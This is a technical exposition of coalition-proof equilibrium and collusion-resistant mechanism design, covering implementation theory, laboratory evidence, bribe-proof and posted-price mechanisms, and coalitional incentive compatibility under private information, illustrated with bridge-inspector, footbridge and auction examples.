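*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies coalition-proof Nash equilibrium to the implementation of social choice rules, as well as to oligopoly and entry deterrence. One question is whether coalition-proof implementation requires Maskin monotonicity, as Nash and strong implementation do.

Suppose $m$ is a coalition-proof equilibrium in state $\theta$ and produces $a$, and $a$ falls in nobody's ranking when the state changes to $\theta'$. If $m$ is not coalition-proof in $\theta'$, some group $C$ has a self-enforcing deviation there that produces an outcome $b$ its members all prefer. As before, each member must already have preferred $b$ to $a$ in $\theta$:

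$$u_i(b,\theta') > u_i(a,\theta') \;\Rightarrow\; u_i(b,\theta) > u_i(a,\theta)\quad\text{for every } i \in C.$$

Under strong equilibrium, this completes the proof, because $C$ would have deviated in $\theta$. Under coalition-proof equilibrium, the deviation must also be self-enforcing in $\theta$, which depends on how the members of $C$ rank $b$ against outcomes that some of them could reach by deviating again. Monotonicity restricts only comparisons with $a$, so a deviation can be self-enforcing in $\theta'$ but not in $\theta$, and the proof fails at this step.

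The two inspectors provide a counterexample. Their four combinations of messages are the same as before, and the result of each is a separate outcome. If the bridge is safe, an inspector who disputes the claim alone feels guilty about making a false accusation, so his payoff is 2 instead of 4. All other payoffs stay the same. When the bridge is unsafe, the authority wants the outcome that results from both inspectors disputing the claim, and when it is safe, the outcome that results from both backing it.

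When the bridge is safe, joint backing and joint disputing are both Nash equilibria, but joint backing gives each inspector 3 and joint disputing gives each only 1, so only joint backing is coalition-proof. When the bridge is unsafe, joint disputing is the only coalition-proof equilibrium. The mechanism therefore fully implements the authority's rule in coalition-proof equilibrium.

This rule violates monotonicity, so no mechanism can implement it in Nash or strong equilibrium. In both states, each inspector ranks joint disputing third, above only the outcome in which he alone backs the claim. Its rank doesn't fall for either inspector when the bridge is safe, yet the authority no longer wants it. The lie is unstable in one state, which gives the authority information it could not get if the inspectors always acted alone or could always make binding agreements.

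Boylan's *Coalition-proof implementation* (1998) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such implementation. In settings with money, he concludes that every choice function is implementable if people's utility is bounded in everything except money and is either analytic or quasi-linear. With quasi-linear utility, each extra unit of money adds the same amount to a person's payoff. A choice function in such a setting can violate Maskin monotonicity, for example by cancelling a project exactly when everyone comes to value it more. Keiding and Peleg call Boylan's condition weak monotonicity and describe his setting as essentially a generalised model of lobbying.

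### Which groups can have which powers

Without money, the distribution of power among groups limits what a designer can do. Keiding and Peleg describe this distribution with effectivity functions, assuming a finite number of outcomes and allowing all rankings without ties. They show that there is a mechanism that gives groups particular powers and has a coalition-proof equilibrium in every state exactly when those powers meet two conditions.

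- *Superadditivity.* If one group can force the outcome into a set $B$, and a group with no members in common with it can force the outcome into $C$, then together they can force it into $B \cap C$.
- *Maximality.* If a group cannot force the outcome into $B$, the other reporters can keep it out of $B$.

Strong equilibrium requires maximality and a core that is nonempty whatever the reporters' rankings. Keiding and Peleg's two conditions hold if any two of three reporters can force any outcome and one alone can force nothing. With these powers, however, the core is empty in Maskin's cyclic state, where reporter 1 ranks the outcomes $a,b,c$, reporter 2 ranks them $c,a,b$ and reporter 3 ranks them $b,c,a$.

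Keiding and Peleg's mechanism has a coalition-proof equilibrium there that produces $a$. Reporters 2 and 3 both prefer $c$ to $a$ and can force it together. But if they try, reporter 3 can change the outcome to $b$, his favourite, by changing only his own message. Reporter 2 likes $b$ least, so he cannot rely on reporter 3 to keep their agreement.

The rule this mechanism implements also satisfies no veto power. If two reporters rank the same outcome first, they can force it and neither has a reason to deviate, so it is the only coalition-proof outcome. Maskin's impossibility theorem for three reporters and three outcomes therefore does not carry over to coalition-proof equilibrium.

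Keiding and Peleg show that the rule that accepts every Pareto optimal outcome cannot be implemented in coalition-proof equilibrium, although it can be implemented in Nash equilibrium with three or more reporters. Under this rule, a group that leaves anyone out cannot exclude any outcome, because a reporter outside the group may rank that outcome first, which makes it Pareto optimal. The rule therefore fails maximality, which requires either the group or the remaining reporters to be able to exclude some outcome.

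Their theorem concerns powers, and several rules can give groups the same powers. The theorem guarantees that a designer can implement at least one of these rules, but it may not be the one he wants. Maximality is still a useful first test, because a designer cannot implement any rule that fails it.

### Voting on several issues

When voters choose a point on a line and each likes points less the further they are from his ideal in either direction, no group gains by misreporting to a median scheme. Groups can gain when they vote on several issues at once. Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, prove that honest voting is still coalition-proof under every generalised median scheme. Such a scheme decides each issue separately, by specifying which groups of voters can set an upper limit on the outcome. Majority voting on a list of yes-or-no proposals is a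 simple example.

In one example, three voters decide on three proposals by majority vote. Each voter's payoff is the sum of his values for the proposals that pass.

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| Voter 2 | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| Voter 3 | −1 | −2 | 4 |

If all the voters vote honestly, each proposal gets one vote and fails, so everyone's payoff is 0. If they all agree to vote yes on everything, each voter's payoff is 1. No voter can change any result alone, so this agreement is a Nash equilibrium.

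But voters 1 and 2 can then both vote against the third proposal, which raises their payoffs to 3 and leaves voter 3 with −3. Neither gains by breaking this second agreement. Voter 1, for example, would like to defeat the second proposal, but the other two votes are enough to pass it. The three-way deal is therefore not self-enforcing, and honest voting is coalition-proof even though all three would do better under the deal.

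In the thermostat example, the weaker standard of coalition-proofness rules out the equilibrium in which three people all name 30 degrees and all hate the result, because they can switch together to honest reports and nobody gains by leaving that plan. However, the theorem doesn't establish that honest voting is the only coalition-proof equilibrium.

### Plans that coordinate random choices

In the matching game, players 1 and 2 did badly because they tossed separate coins. If they can talk, they can toss one coin and both follow it. Moreno and Wooders therefore let an agreement be any probability distribution over combinations of actions. A mediator draws a combination and privately tells each player what to do. Before reading their instructions, members of a group may hand them to a second mediator, who replaces them according to the group's own plan. The test for whether a deviation is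 self-enforcing is the same as before.

The matching game then has exactly one coalition-proof equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 both choose heads or both choose tails, with equal probability, and player 3 independently chooses heads or tails with equal probability. Each player's expected payoff is 0. No group has a profitable deviation because neither the pair nor player 3 can predict the other's choice.

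Correlation can also remove an equilibrium. Suppose two firms consider entering a market that can support only one. Each gets −2 if both enter and 0 if neither does, while a lone entrant gets 1 and the other firm −1. Entering with probability 1/2 each is coalition-proof in the original sense and gives each firm an expected payoff of −1/2. But the firms can reduce the chance of entering together by adding one round of announcements, in which each announces entry with probability 3/4. If exactly one announces entry, both do as they announced. Otherwise, each enters with probability 1/2. This plan raises each firm's expected payoff to −5/16, and neither gains by departing from it.

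Moreno and Wooders also give a condition that guarantees a coalition-proof equilibrium exists. It concerns the actions that remain after repeatedly removing every action that does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. If one plan using only these actions is at least as good for everyone as every other such plan, it is coalition-proof. In particular, if only one combination of actions survives, it is coalition-proof. This is a practical goal for mechanism design, because a designer doesn't need to check every possible coalition if only honest messages survive.

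### Communication before play in the laboratory

Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, had people play the matching game for money. Each group had a Blue, a Red and a White player, who each chose a circle or a square. If all three choices matched, Blue and Red earned $7.50 each and White earned nothing. Otherwise White earned $15 and the others nothing. Before choosing, the players exchanged typed messages for 15 minutes, publicly and in private pairs. They were anonymous and played only once. The table shows the results of 69 plays.

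| | White chose circle | White chose square |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Red both chose circle | 18 | 15 |
| Blue and Red both chose square | 13 | 13 |
| Blue and Red chose differently | 6 | 4 |

Blue and Red made the same choice in 59 plays and won 31. If all three players had tossed separate coins, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, Blue and Red would have matched in about 35 plays and won about 17. Under the coalition-proof plan, they would always match and win about half the time. Statistical tests rejected Nash equilibrium, while the coalition-proof plan fitted the data once Moreno and Wooders allowed for mistakes.

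This is good evidence that people use a private channel to coordinate, and that a designer should not assume they act independently. It is weaker evidence for coalition-proofness. Blue and Red always won or lost together, so neither had a reason to betray the other. The predicted plan also withstands every group deviation, self-enforcing or not, so the experiment could not distinguish coalition-proofness from the stronger standard.

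In *An experiment on credibility and communication structure*, Grandjean, Mantovani and colleagues (2014) varied who could talk to whom in a three-player game. The game had one equilibrium that was better for everyone than another, but a pair could gain by jointly leaving the better one. Players reached the better equilibrium only when messages were public. This matched their theory, which predicted that players would ignore messages and settle for the worse equilibrium when pairs could talk privately.

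### Finding an equilibrium, or measuring the lack of one

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, prove that a three-player game can lack a coalition-proof equilibrium even when players can correlate their choices. In their version, players decide whether to deviate before they receive any instructions.

They propose looking instead for the plan that minimises the largest average gain any group could make by deviating. Such a plan always exists in a finite game. In the two inspectors' game with an unsafe bridge, having both inspectors dispute the claim does badly by this measure, because they could each gain 2 by deviating together. In the best plan, both inspectors back the claim with probability 2/3 and both dispute it with probability 1/3. An inspector who deviates alone by always disputing then gains 2/3 on average. If both deviate by always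 backing the claim, each also gains 2/3 on average.

Unlike coalition-proofness, this measure counts the pair's gain from a joint lie even though both would break the pact. It also assumes that group members can share their gains. A designer could use it to see how strong the incentive to collude is under a mechanism when colluders can make binding agreements, but not to predict what happens when they can't.

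Computing the plan is difficult when there are many players. Liu and colleagues show that even an approximate solution is NP-hard to find when only single players can deviate, so no fast general method is likely to exist. Their algorithm is efficient if each player's payoff depends on few others and these dependencies form a nearly tree-like network. Most mechanisms for reporters lack this structure, because every report can affect a decision that matters to everyone. A linear program can still handle a small panel, since three inspectors with ten possible messages each have only 1,000 combinations.

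Kapron and Samieefar (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, study coalition-proof equilibrium with groups up to a fixed size. They assume that payoffs are concave in the joint choices of any set of players, which roughly means diminishing returns. Under these conditions, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general.

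### When a designer can rely on broken promises

Coalition-proofness protects the designer only if colluders cannot bind themselves. Keiding and Peleg point out that once binding agreements are possible, any joint improvement can upset an equilibrium, so only strong equilibria are safe. The rules of the 1998 experiment suggest how to prevent such agreements. The players were anonymous because breaking a promise to someone who knows you can have consequences, and because anonymity ruled out credible promises of side payments. They played only once, partly because repetition would have let them renegotiate. Inspectors who share an office and will examine the next bridge together meet neither condition.

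A defector must also be able to change her report without the others noticing in time to respond. If Ben waits to see Cleo submit her message before sending his, she cannot switch to "restrict" after he has sent it. The authority can make defection easier by collecting reports separately and letting each inspector revise theirs privately until the deadline. It should also avoid publishing who said what, since that would let Ben punish Cleo later.

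Requiring deviations to be self-enforcing rules out only pacts that a member would gain by breaking. Two inspectors who both want the bridge open above all else, for example, will keep their agreement even without a contract.

In the extended bridge example, the authority does not have to rely on reporters breaking their promises to each other. The table adds coalition-proof equilibrium to the earlier comparison of the canonical and unanimity mechanisms.

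| Equilibrium concept | Canonical mechanism | Unanimity mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | works | fails |
| Coalition-proof | works | works |
| Strong | fails | works |

If the inspectors can talk to each other but the authority doesn't know whether they can make binding agreements, the unanimity mechanism is safer. The canonical mechanism is better if they may be unable to coordinate at all.

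## Side payments and mechanisms in which truth is a dominant strategy

Most of the mechanisms so far make honesty a reporter's best choice only if the others are honest too. Sometimes a designer can make honesty a *dominant strategy*, meaning that no other message serves the reporter better, whatever the others send. Honesty is dominant with the median thermostat, so nobody there has to guess what the others will say. But dominance only rules out gains from one person changing their own report. A pair can still gain by misreporting together, especially if they can pay each other.

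### A tax that keeps each person honest

Gita, Hugo and Ida can build a footbridge for 10 and split the cost equally. The bridge is worth 4 to Gita, 4 to Hugo and 1 to Ida. Its total value is 9, which is less than it costs, so they should not build it. If they did, each would pay 10/3, so Gita and Hugo would each gain 2/3 and Ida would lose 7/3.

The *pivotal mechanism* asks each person $i$ to report this net value as $w_i$. The bridge goes ahead if the reports add up to zero or more. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays the designer a tax of $\left|\sum_{j \neq i} w_j\right|$, which is what the change costs the others according to their own reports. A person who secures the bridge by exaggerating therefore pays more in tax than the bridge is worth to him, and a person who blocks it by exaggerating pays at least as much as blocking it is worth to him, so reporting truthfully is a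 dominant strategy.

| Reports by Gita, Hugo, Ida | Bridge | Payoffs of Gita, Hugo, Ida |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 2/3, −7/3 (all honest) | no | 0, 0, −4/3 |
| 10, 2/3, −7/3 | yes | −1, 2/3, −7/3 |
| 10, 10, −7/3 | yes | 2/3, 2/3, −7/3 |
| −1, 2/3, −7/3 | no | 0, 0, 0 |

If everyone is honest, Ida's report stops the bridge and she pays a tax of 4/3. If Gita alone exaggerates, she gets the bridge but pays a tax of 5/3, more than her gain of 2/3. If Hugo exaggerates too, the bridge would go ahead without Gita's report and also without Hugo's, so neither pays a tax. Each gains 2/3, while Ida loses 7/3.

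Neither colluder gains by backing out. As long as Hugo reports 10, Gita gets 2/3 whether she reports 10 or the truth, and stopping the bridge would cost her 23/3 in tax. Their pact is therefore self-enforcing without a contract or a payment, so honest reporting is not coalition-proof even though it is dominant for all three people.

If reporters can pay each other, Ida can collude too. When Gita reports −1, there is still no bridge, but Ida's report no longer changes the outcome, so she avoids the tax of 4/3, and this costs Gita nothing. If Ida pays Gita 2/3, both end up 2/3 better off than under honest reporting, and the designer loses the tax revenue. Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, calls a mechanism *bribe-proof* if nobody gains by misreporting alone and no one can profitably pay another person to misreport.

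Side payments can defeat mechanisms that otherwise resist groups of any size. *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) gives an example in which 100 people bid for copies of a good with a fixed production cost of 100. The mechanism finds the largest number $k$ of people who each bid at least $100/k$ and charges each of them $100/k$. One person values a copy at 0.99, ninety-eight value it at 1, and the last values it at 100. If all are honest, only the last person buys, at a price of 100, and gains nothing. If the first person bids 1 instead, everyone buys at 1, so he loses 0.01 and the last person gains 99. He would refuse to do this without a side payment, but a bribe of 1 more than covers his loss.

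### No efficient mechanism is safe

Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that groups that pool their payoffs can manipulate any mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy for individuals and carries out the project exactly when its total net value is at least zero. Redesigning the tax therefore cannot stop such pacts while meeting both conditions. This remains true even if the designer worries only about groups of one particular size, smaller than the whole population.

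The argument is short for a pair. Efficiency and dominance together force the mechanism into a form known as a *Groves mechanism*. Reporter $i$ receives $\sum_{j \neq i} w_j + h_i$ if the project goes ahead and $h_i$ if it does not, where $h_i$ can depend on the others' reports but not on his own. The pivotal mechanism is one example. Suppose the people outside the pair report $W$ in total, and hold their reports fixed. Together, reporters 1 and 2 receive

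$$2W + w_1 + w_2 + h_1(w_2) + h_2(w_1)$$

if the project goes ahead, and $h_1(w_2) + h_2(w_1)$ if it does not.

If the pair cannot gain by misreporting, their total must be the same for all reports that lead to the same decision, since otherwise they would choose whichever reports paid most. For any two values of $w_2$, some $w_1$ is low enough to stop the project in both cases, so $h_1$ must be the same for both. Hence $h_1$ is constant, and by the same argument so is $h_2$. But then the total when the project goes ahead rises with $w_1 + w_2$, so the pair gains by exaggerating.

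The designer can avoid this problem if she knows who colludes with whom, because she can then treat each group as a single reporter. Gita and Hugo would jointly report 4/3, and they would have to pay a tax of 7/3 to get the bridge built.

Green and Laffont also give reasons not to worry too much about collusion by small groups in a large population. Colluders who misjudge the others can lose. In one example, two people with net values of 1 each report 3 to overcome a third person's −3. If the third person reports −5 instead, each colluder pays a tax of 2 for a project worth 1. Any small group is also less likely to affect the decision as the population grows. If net values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the chance that any group smaller than about the sixth root of the population can gain a given amount per member tends to zero. However, the sixth root of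 a million is only 10, and this result about large populations does not show that a panel of three is safe from collusion.

### Colluders who do not know each other's values

Ida's bribe works if she knows that Gita favours the bridge. Suppose Ida doesn't know this, and offers Gita 2/3 to report −1 if Gita says that her true net value is 2/3. If Gita's true net value is actually −1, she can claim that it is 2/3 and collect the bribe, so Ida pays for a report that Gita would have made anyway.

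Crémer (1996), in *Manipulation by Coalition Under Asymmetric Information*, studied collusion in decisions with two outcomes. The colluders need an inner mechanism that sets their false reports and payments based on the values they report to it. Crémer requires truth-telling to be a dominant strategy in this inner mechanism too. Schummer explains that some Groves mechanisms then resist manipulation by every pair. Groups of three can still manipulate all of them, but two of the three can always manipulate the group's own scheme. Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, note that Crémer does not require colluders to be willing to take part.

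The pivotal mechanism does not resist every pair. Gita and Hugo can agree to report 10 each if both say they favour the bridge, and to report honestly otherwise. Neither has a reason to lie to the other, because someone who favours the bridge can do no better than get it without a tax, someone who opposes it gains nothing by pretending to favour it, and the agreement involves no bribe. Ida's net value is at least −10/3, because the bridge is worth at least zero to her, so the pair run no risk of a tax if she reports honestly. Hidden values protect the designer from deals that depend on a price, but they do not prevent collusion between people who want the same outcome.

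### Why fixed prices resist collusion

A *posted price* is a take-it-or-leave-it offer that the seller sets before anyone reports. If parking permits cost 5, Ada's report affects only whether she gets one. Any group's total payoff is highest if each member buys exactly when a permit is worth more than 5 to them, so nobody has a reason to offer a bribe.

Goldberg and Hartline prove a converse for settings in which each person either gets a good or does not. If no pair can raise its total expected payoff by misreporting, nobody's chance of getting the good at a given bid can depend on anyone else's bid. To see why, suppose Ada bids $\epsilon$ above her true value. She loses at most $\epsilon$ times the resulting change in her chance of winning, and Ben cannot gain more than she loses, or a bribe would be worthwhile. A rise of size $d$ can be split into $k$ equal steps, and the same bound applies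 to each because her true value could be the bid at which that step starts. Ben's total gain is therefore at most $d/k$ times the total change in Ada's chance. This tends to zero as $k$ grows, so Ben gains nothing from Ada's higher bid. The same reasoning in reverse shows that he loses nothing either.

This protection limits the share of the highest possible value that the seller can guarantee when goods are scarce. Suppose there is one item and three bidders, and the seller wants at least half the highest possible value on average. If only one bidder values the item, at 1, and the others value it at 0, he must get it with probability at least 1/2. The seller doesn't know which bidder this will be, so the same must hold for each. Since nobody's chance can depend on the other bids, each must still get the item with probability at least 1/2 when all three value it at 1. The seller would then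 have to give out at least 1.5 items on average, which is impossible with only one. With enough bidders, the same argument rules out guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the highest value.

*Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva and Aswani, 2025) gives an example that compares an efficient auction with a posted price. A seller has three units of an item, and five bidders value a unit at 1, 70, 101, 102 and 103. In the usual efficient auction, the three highest bidders win and pay the highest losing bid, which is 70. If the bidders with values 101 and 103 collude, the bidder with value 101 can bid 0. The price then falls to 1, and the pair's joint gain rises from 64 to 102. Revenue falls from 210 to 3, and the total value of the items to the winners falls from 306 to 275. A posted price of 100 would sell the items to the three bidders who value them most, and the pair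 could not gain by colluding, but the seller would have to know the values in advance to choose that price. At a price of 50, four bidders would want the three items, and at 102.5 only one would buy.

Kudva and Aswani offer a partial remedy that uses an ordinary auction for honest bidders and a posted price for colluders, but it requires a reliable way to tell them apart. Goldberg and Hartline offer another, which estimates demand from the bids and rounds the estimate randomly, so that a few colluders rarely change it. With $k$ items and at most $t$ colluders, the chance that the colluders gain is of order $t/k$, and the auction still achieves a fixed fraction of the highest value on average. Making collusion harder to arrange does not always allow more mechanisms. Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, study transaction fees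 and count only collusion that is itself incentive-compatible and benefits everyone involved. They still find that, with a single bidder, the only mechanisms that work are posted prices that are not too high.

Bribery is harder to prevent for a shared decision such as the footbridge, because any change one person's report makes to the decision affects everyone. Schummer shows that if people can hold a sufficiently rich range of values, a bribe-proof mechanism must choose the same outcome and the same payments whatever they report, even if part of every bribe is lost. Under narrower assumptions, a bribe-proof mechanism can still respond to reports. Suppose each degree away from a person's ideal temperature costs him exactly 1. The median thermostat is then bribe-proof, because moving the temperature costs the median person at least as much as anyone else gains. But if the thermostat accepts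 only whole degrees, a median person whose ideal is 20.4 loses just 0.2 when it moves from 20 to 21, while someone whose ideal is 23 gains 1 and would pay him to allow it.

### When nobody can pay

Without payments, more mechanisms can make honesty a dominant strategy, but people can still get stuck in an equilibrium with the wrong outcome. Bochet and Tumennasan (2016), in *Prevalence of Truthtelling and Implementation*, address this with *coalitional secure implementation*. It requires that, in every state, some combination of dominant strategies is a strong equilibrium with the right outcome, and every strong equilibrium has that outcome. They use a stricter form of strong equilibrium, in which a group deviates if at least one member gains and none loses.

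Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have offices 1, 2 and 3 and want to exchange them. Each points to the owner of the office they like best. People who form a cycle trade and leave, and the rest repeat the process. Ada ranks office 2 first and her own second. Ben ranks office 1 first, office 3 second and his own last. Cleo likes office 2 best. If all three are honest, Ada and Ben swap.

But suppose Ada claims to like her own office best and Ben claims to like Cleo's. Ben and Cleo then swap. Neither Ada nor Ben can improve on this alone, because Ada would point to Ben while he points to Cleo, and Ben would point to Ada while she points to herself. These reports are therefore a Nash equilibrium with the wrong outcome. If Ada and Ben both tell the truth, each gets their favourite office.

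This works for any rule that is *strategy-proof* and *non-bossy*, provided that people care only about what they themselves receive and can rank those possibilities in any strict order. A rule is strategy-proof if honesty is a dominant strategy, and non-bossy if nobody can change what someone else receives without changing what he receives himself. Under these conditions, whenever false reports lead to the wrong outcome, some group can make all its members better off by reporting truthfully. No part of that group would then gain by lying again, so the result also holds for coalition-proof equilibrium.

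If people can be indifferent between outcomes, Bochet and Tumennasan need different conditions for a mechanism that asks people only for their preferences. First, no group can lie in a way that helps one member and hurts none. Second, whenever false reports change the outcome, some group can deviate from those reports in a way that helps one member and hurts none.

An auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid can have a strong equilibrium with the wrong winner. Suppose two bidders value an item at 10 and 6. If the first bids 0 and the second bids 12, the second gets the item for nothing, and the first would have to pay 12 to win it. The auction also violates non-bossiness, because a losing bidder can lower the winner's price at no cost to himself, as Gita did when she cut Ida's tax.

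For shared decisions, non-bossiness holds automatically, since everyone gets the same outcome. But if strict rankings are unrestricted and a rule can select three or more outcomes, strategy-proofness, like monotonicity, forces the rule to always follow the same person's ranking. The concept also doesn't protect against bribes. Suppose Cleo values office 2 at 5 more than her own office, while Ada values it at only 1 more than hers. Cleo can pay Ada 3 to say she prefers to keep her current office.

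### Payments among voters

Payments can also stop a group from making a bad decision. If Gita, Hugo and Ida vote on the footbridge by simple majority, Gita and Hugo will build it, although the three together lose 1. Suppose they can first promise each other payments that depend on the result. Ida could buy Hugo's vote for slightly more than 2/3, but Gita could then pay him to switch back. To end the bidding, Ida must promise 4/3 in total if there is no bridge, for example 2/3 to each of the others. Gita and Hugo then have nothing to gain by building it. Ida pays her neighbours the same amount she would have paid in tax under the pivotal mechanism.

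Lazrak and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, prove a general result of this kind for committees choosing between a reform and the status quo. If members know what the reform is worth to one another and its total value is positive, strong equilibria always exist and the reform passes in all of them. When members keep total payments as low as possible, those who gain most from the reform pay those who gain less or lose, though the exact split can vary.

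Even a reform with majority support may need such payments to pass. Suppose the first of three voters would gain 5 from the reform, the second would gain 1 and the third would lose 2. The third voter can offer the second 1.5 to vote against the reform, which leaves both of them better off than if it passed. The first voter can prevent this by promising the second 1 if the reform passes, because the third would then have to pay the second at least 2, which is as much as the third would lose from the reform.

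The promises must be enforceable, and nobody may withdraw one without the recipient's consent. If Ida could cancel her promise to Gita once Hugo's vote was secure, Gita would start bidding for Hugo again. Lazrak and Zhang show that without this restriction a Nash equilibrium may not exist.

*Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* considers more than two alternatives under a consensus rule, which works like the unanimity mechanism with a default as the status quo. Payments make unanimous support easier to reach. In one example, five people value the default at 4, 1, 3, 2 and 3 and a new alternative at 2, 1, 2, 1 and 11. The first, third and fourth would veto the change, but the fifth can promise them 2, 1 and 1 if it goes ahead. Nobody then loses, and the fifth person still gains 4. Under the consensus rule, a strong equilibrium with such payments always exists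 and selects an alternative with the highest total value. For other voting rules, the paper gives only conditions that a profitable group deviation must meet, which don't guarantee that payments produce a stable outcome. The consensus-rule result depends on outsiders adjusting their votes when a group changes its promises. If they don't, equilibrium can fail to exist even in very simple cases.

In both models, payments favour the outcome worth most to the voters in total. This helps a designer who also wants to maximise that total, as in the footbridge example. But the three bridge inspectors each gain 1 from a "safe" verdict, so their total is highest when they pass the bridge, even when it is unsafe. If one of them had scruples worth less than 2 to him, the other two could pay him to report "safe" as well.

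## Joint deviations when each reporter has private information

Lazrak and Zhang's voters know what the reform is worth to one another, and the bridge inspectors have all seen the same bridge. A joint lie is harder to plan if each inspector has examined a different pier. Group members may or may not share what they have seen before they agree on their reports, and each judges the plan by what he believes at that point.

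### Before or after comparing notes

Ada has examined one pier of a bridge and Ben the other. Each pier is equally likely to be sound or cracked, independently of the other. The authority wants to keep the bridge closed and opens it only if both inspectors ask. An inspector who asks alone pays a fine of 3. In the intended equilibrium, neither asks. The table shows what each inspector would gain if the bridge opened, in two versions of the example.

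| | Piers in the same condition | Piers in different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed interests | Ada 3, Ben −1 | Ada −1, Ben 3 |
| Common interests | 1 each | −3 each |

When the inspectors' interests are opposed, each expects to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1 from a joint request, whatever he has found at his own pier. Both would therefore agree to make the request if they kept their findings private. If they share their findings first, one learns that he would lose 1 and refuses.

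With common interests, each expects to lose 1 if they both ask without sharing what they found. If they share their findings and the piers are in the same condition, both gain 1 by asking. They could not achieve this without talking. For example, if they agreed to ask only after finding a crack, Ada would still have an even chance of gaining 1 or paying the fine when her pier is cracked.

Therefore, neither test is stricter than the other. Side payments change this, because with opposed interests the pair always gains 2 in total from opening the bridge. After they share their information, the inspector who gains 3 can pay the other 2, so each has a net gain of 1.

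| What the pair can do | Does it deviate with opposed interests? | With common interests? |
|---|---|---|
| act on each member's own information | yes | no |
| pool information | no | if the piers match |
| pool information and make payments | yes | if the piers match |

Guo, in *Coalition-Proof Mechanisms Under Correlated Information*, assumes both pooling and payments, because a designer who does not know how colluders communicate should prepare for the worst. Let $q$ be the decision rule, $t_i$ reporter $i$'s payment from the designer and $\theta_S$ the true information of group $S$. *Coalitional incentive compatibility* then requires, for every group $S$ and every false report $\hat\theta_S$,

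$$\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(q(\theta_S,\theta_{-S}),\theta)+t_i(\theta_S,\theta_{-S})\,\big|\,\theta_S\big]\;\ge\;\sum_{i\in S}\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(q(\hat\theta_S,\theta_{-S}),\theta)+t_i(\hat\theta_S,\theta_{-S})\,\big|\,\theta_S\big].$$

Other definitions give groups less power. Under some, members can act only on what is common knowledge among them. Under others, members must communicate through a scheme run by a third party, and the scheme must give them a reason to be honest with each other.

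Guo credits Safronov with payments that satisfy the inequality for efficient decisions and also balance the budget when each person's value is independent of the others' and matters only to him. This is consistent with Green and Laffont's theorem, which concerns mechanisms where honesty is a dominant strategy. Here honesty only has to be at least as good as lying on average over what the outsiders may know. Guo asks when payments can do the same if the reporters' information is correlated.

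### Traders who keep their information to themselves

Hahn and Yannelis (2001), in *Coalitional Bayesian Nash implementation in differential information economies*, study groups whose members do not pool their information. The reporters are traders with endowments $e_i$. In state $\omega$, trader $i$ knows only that the state lies in a set $E_i(\omega)$, and $V_i(\omega,x_i)$ is his expected utility from $x_i$ given that knowledge. An allocation $x = e + z$ adds net trades $z$ to the endowments. Each trader's endowment and net trade can depend only on his own information.

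Write $h_i(\sigma)$ for the trade that the mechanism assigns to trader $i$ when the traders use strategies $\sigma$. These strategies are a *coalitional Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if there is no state $\omega$, group $S$ and alternative $\sigma'_S$ such that

$$V_i\big(\omega,\,e_i+h_i(\sigma'_S,\sigma_{-S})\big) > V_i\big(\omega,\,e_i+h_i(\sigma)\big)\quad\text{for every } i\in S.$$

This standard is demanding because it checks the members' expectations only in $\omega$. Ada may expect Ben to follow the plan in other states she considers possible, even if doing so there would make him worse off and he would refuse.

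The theorem gives five conditions on the set of allocations the designer accepts. A *deception* $\alpha$ specifies what each trader claims to have observed, depending on what he actually observed. $\alpha^*$ denotes honest reporting, and $z\circ\alpha$ is the trade that results from $\alpha$. If the claims contradict each other, there is no trade.

1. *Interim individual rationality.* No trader would rather keep his endowment, so $V_i(\omega,x_i)\ge V_i(\omega,e_i)$ for every $i$ and $\omega$.
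2. *Interim efficiency.* There is no state $\omega$ and feasible allocation $x'$ with $V_i(\omega,x'_i)>V_i(\omega,x_i)$ for every $i$.
3. *Coalitional Bayesian incentive compatibility.* No group gains by lying about what its members have observed. There is no $\omega$, $S$ and $\alpha_S$ with $V_i(\omega,e_i+[z\circ(\alpha_S,\alpha^*_{-S})]_i)>V_i(\omega,x_i)$ for every $i\in S$.
4. *Coalitional Bayesian monotonicity.* If a deception $\alpha$ turns an accepted allocation into an unacceptable one, some group can object. There are a state $\omega$, a group $S$ and trades $z'$ with $V_i(\omega,e_i+[z'\circ\alpha]_i)>V_i(\omega,e_i+[z\circ\alpha]_i)$ for every $i\in S$. But when the others are honest, some member never gains from the objection, so that $V_i(\omega',e_i+z_i)\ge V_i(\omega',e_i+[z'\circ(\alpha_S,\alpha^*_{-S})]_i)$ in every state $\omega'$.
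5. *Closure.* Suppose the events $E^1,\dots,E^m$ divide up the states and it is always common knowledge which of them has occurred. If the designer accepts the trades $z^1,\dots,z^m$, he must also accept the plan that uses $z^k$ whenever $E^k$ occurs.

With at least three traders and more than one good, the five conditions together are sufficient. Hahn and Yannelis also argue that each is necessary if every trader can always opt out of trading and the mechanism can produce every feasible trade. Their proof has a small gap for the fourth condition, which requires that the same member of the group fail to gain in every state. Equilibrium guarantees only that some member fails to gain in each state, and this could be a different member each time.

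In their mechanism, each trader reports what he has observed, a list of trades for everyone and a whole number that may be zero.

- If everyone names the same trades and the number zero, and the reported observations are consistent, the trades take effect.
- If a group instead names other trades and a common positive number, it gets them only if some member would not prefer them in any state that the other traders' reports leave possible. Otherwise nobody trades.
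- If the observations contradict each other and someone has named a positive number, nobody trades.
- In most other cases, whoever names the highest number takes the others' goods.

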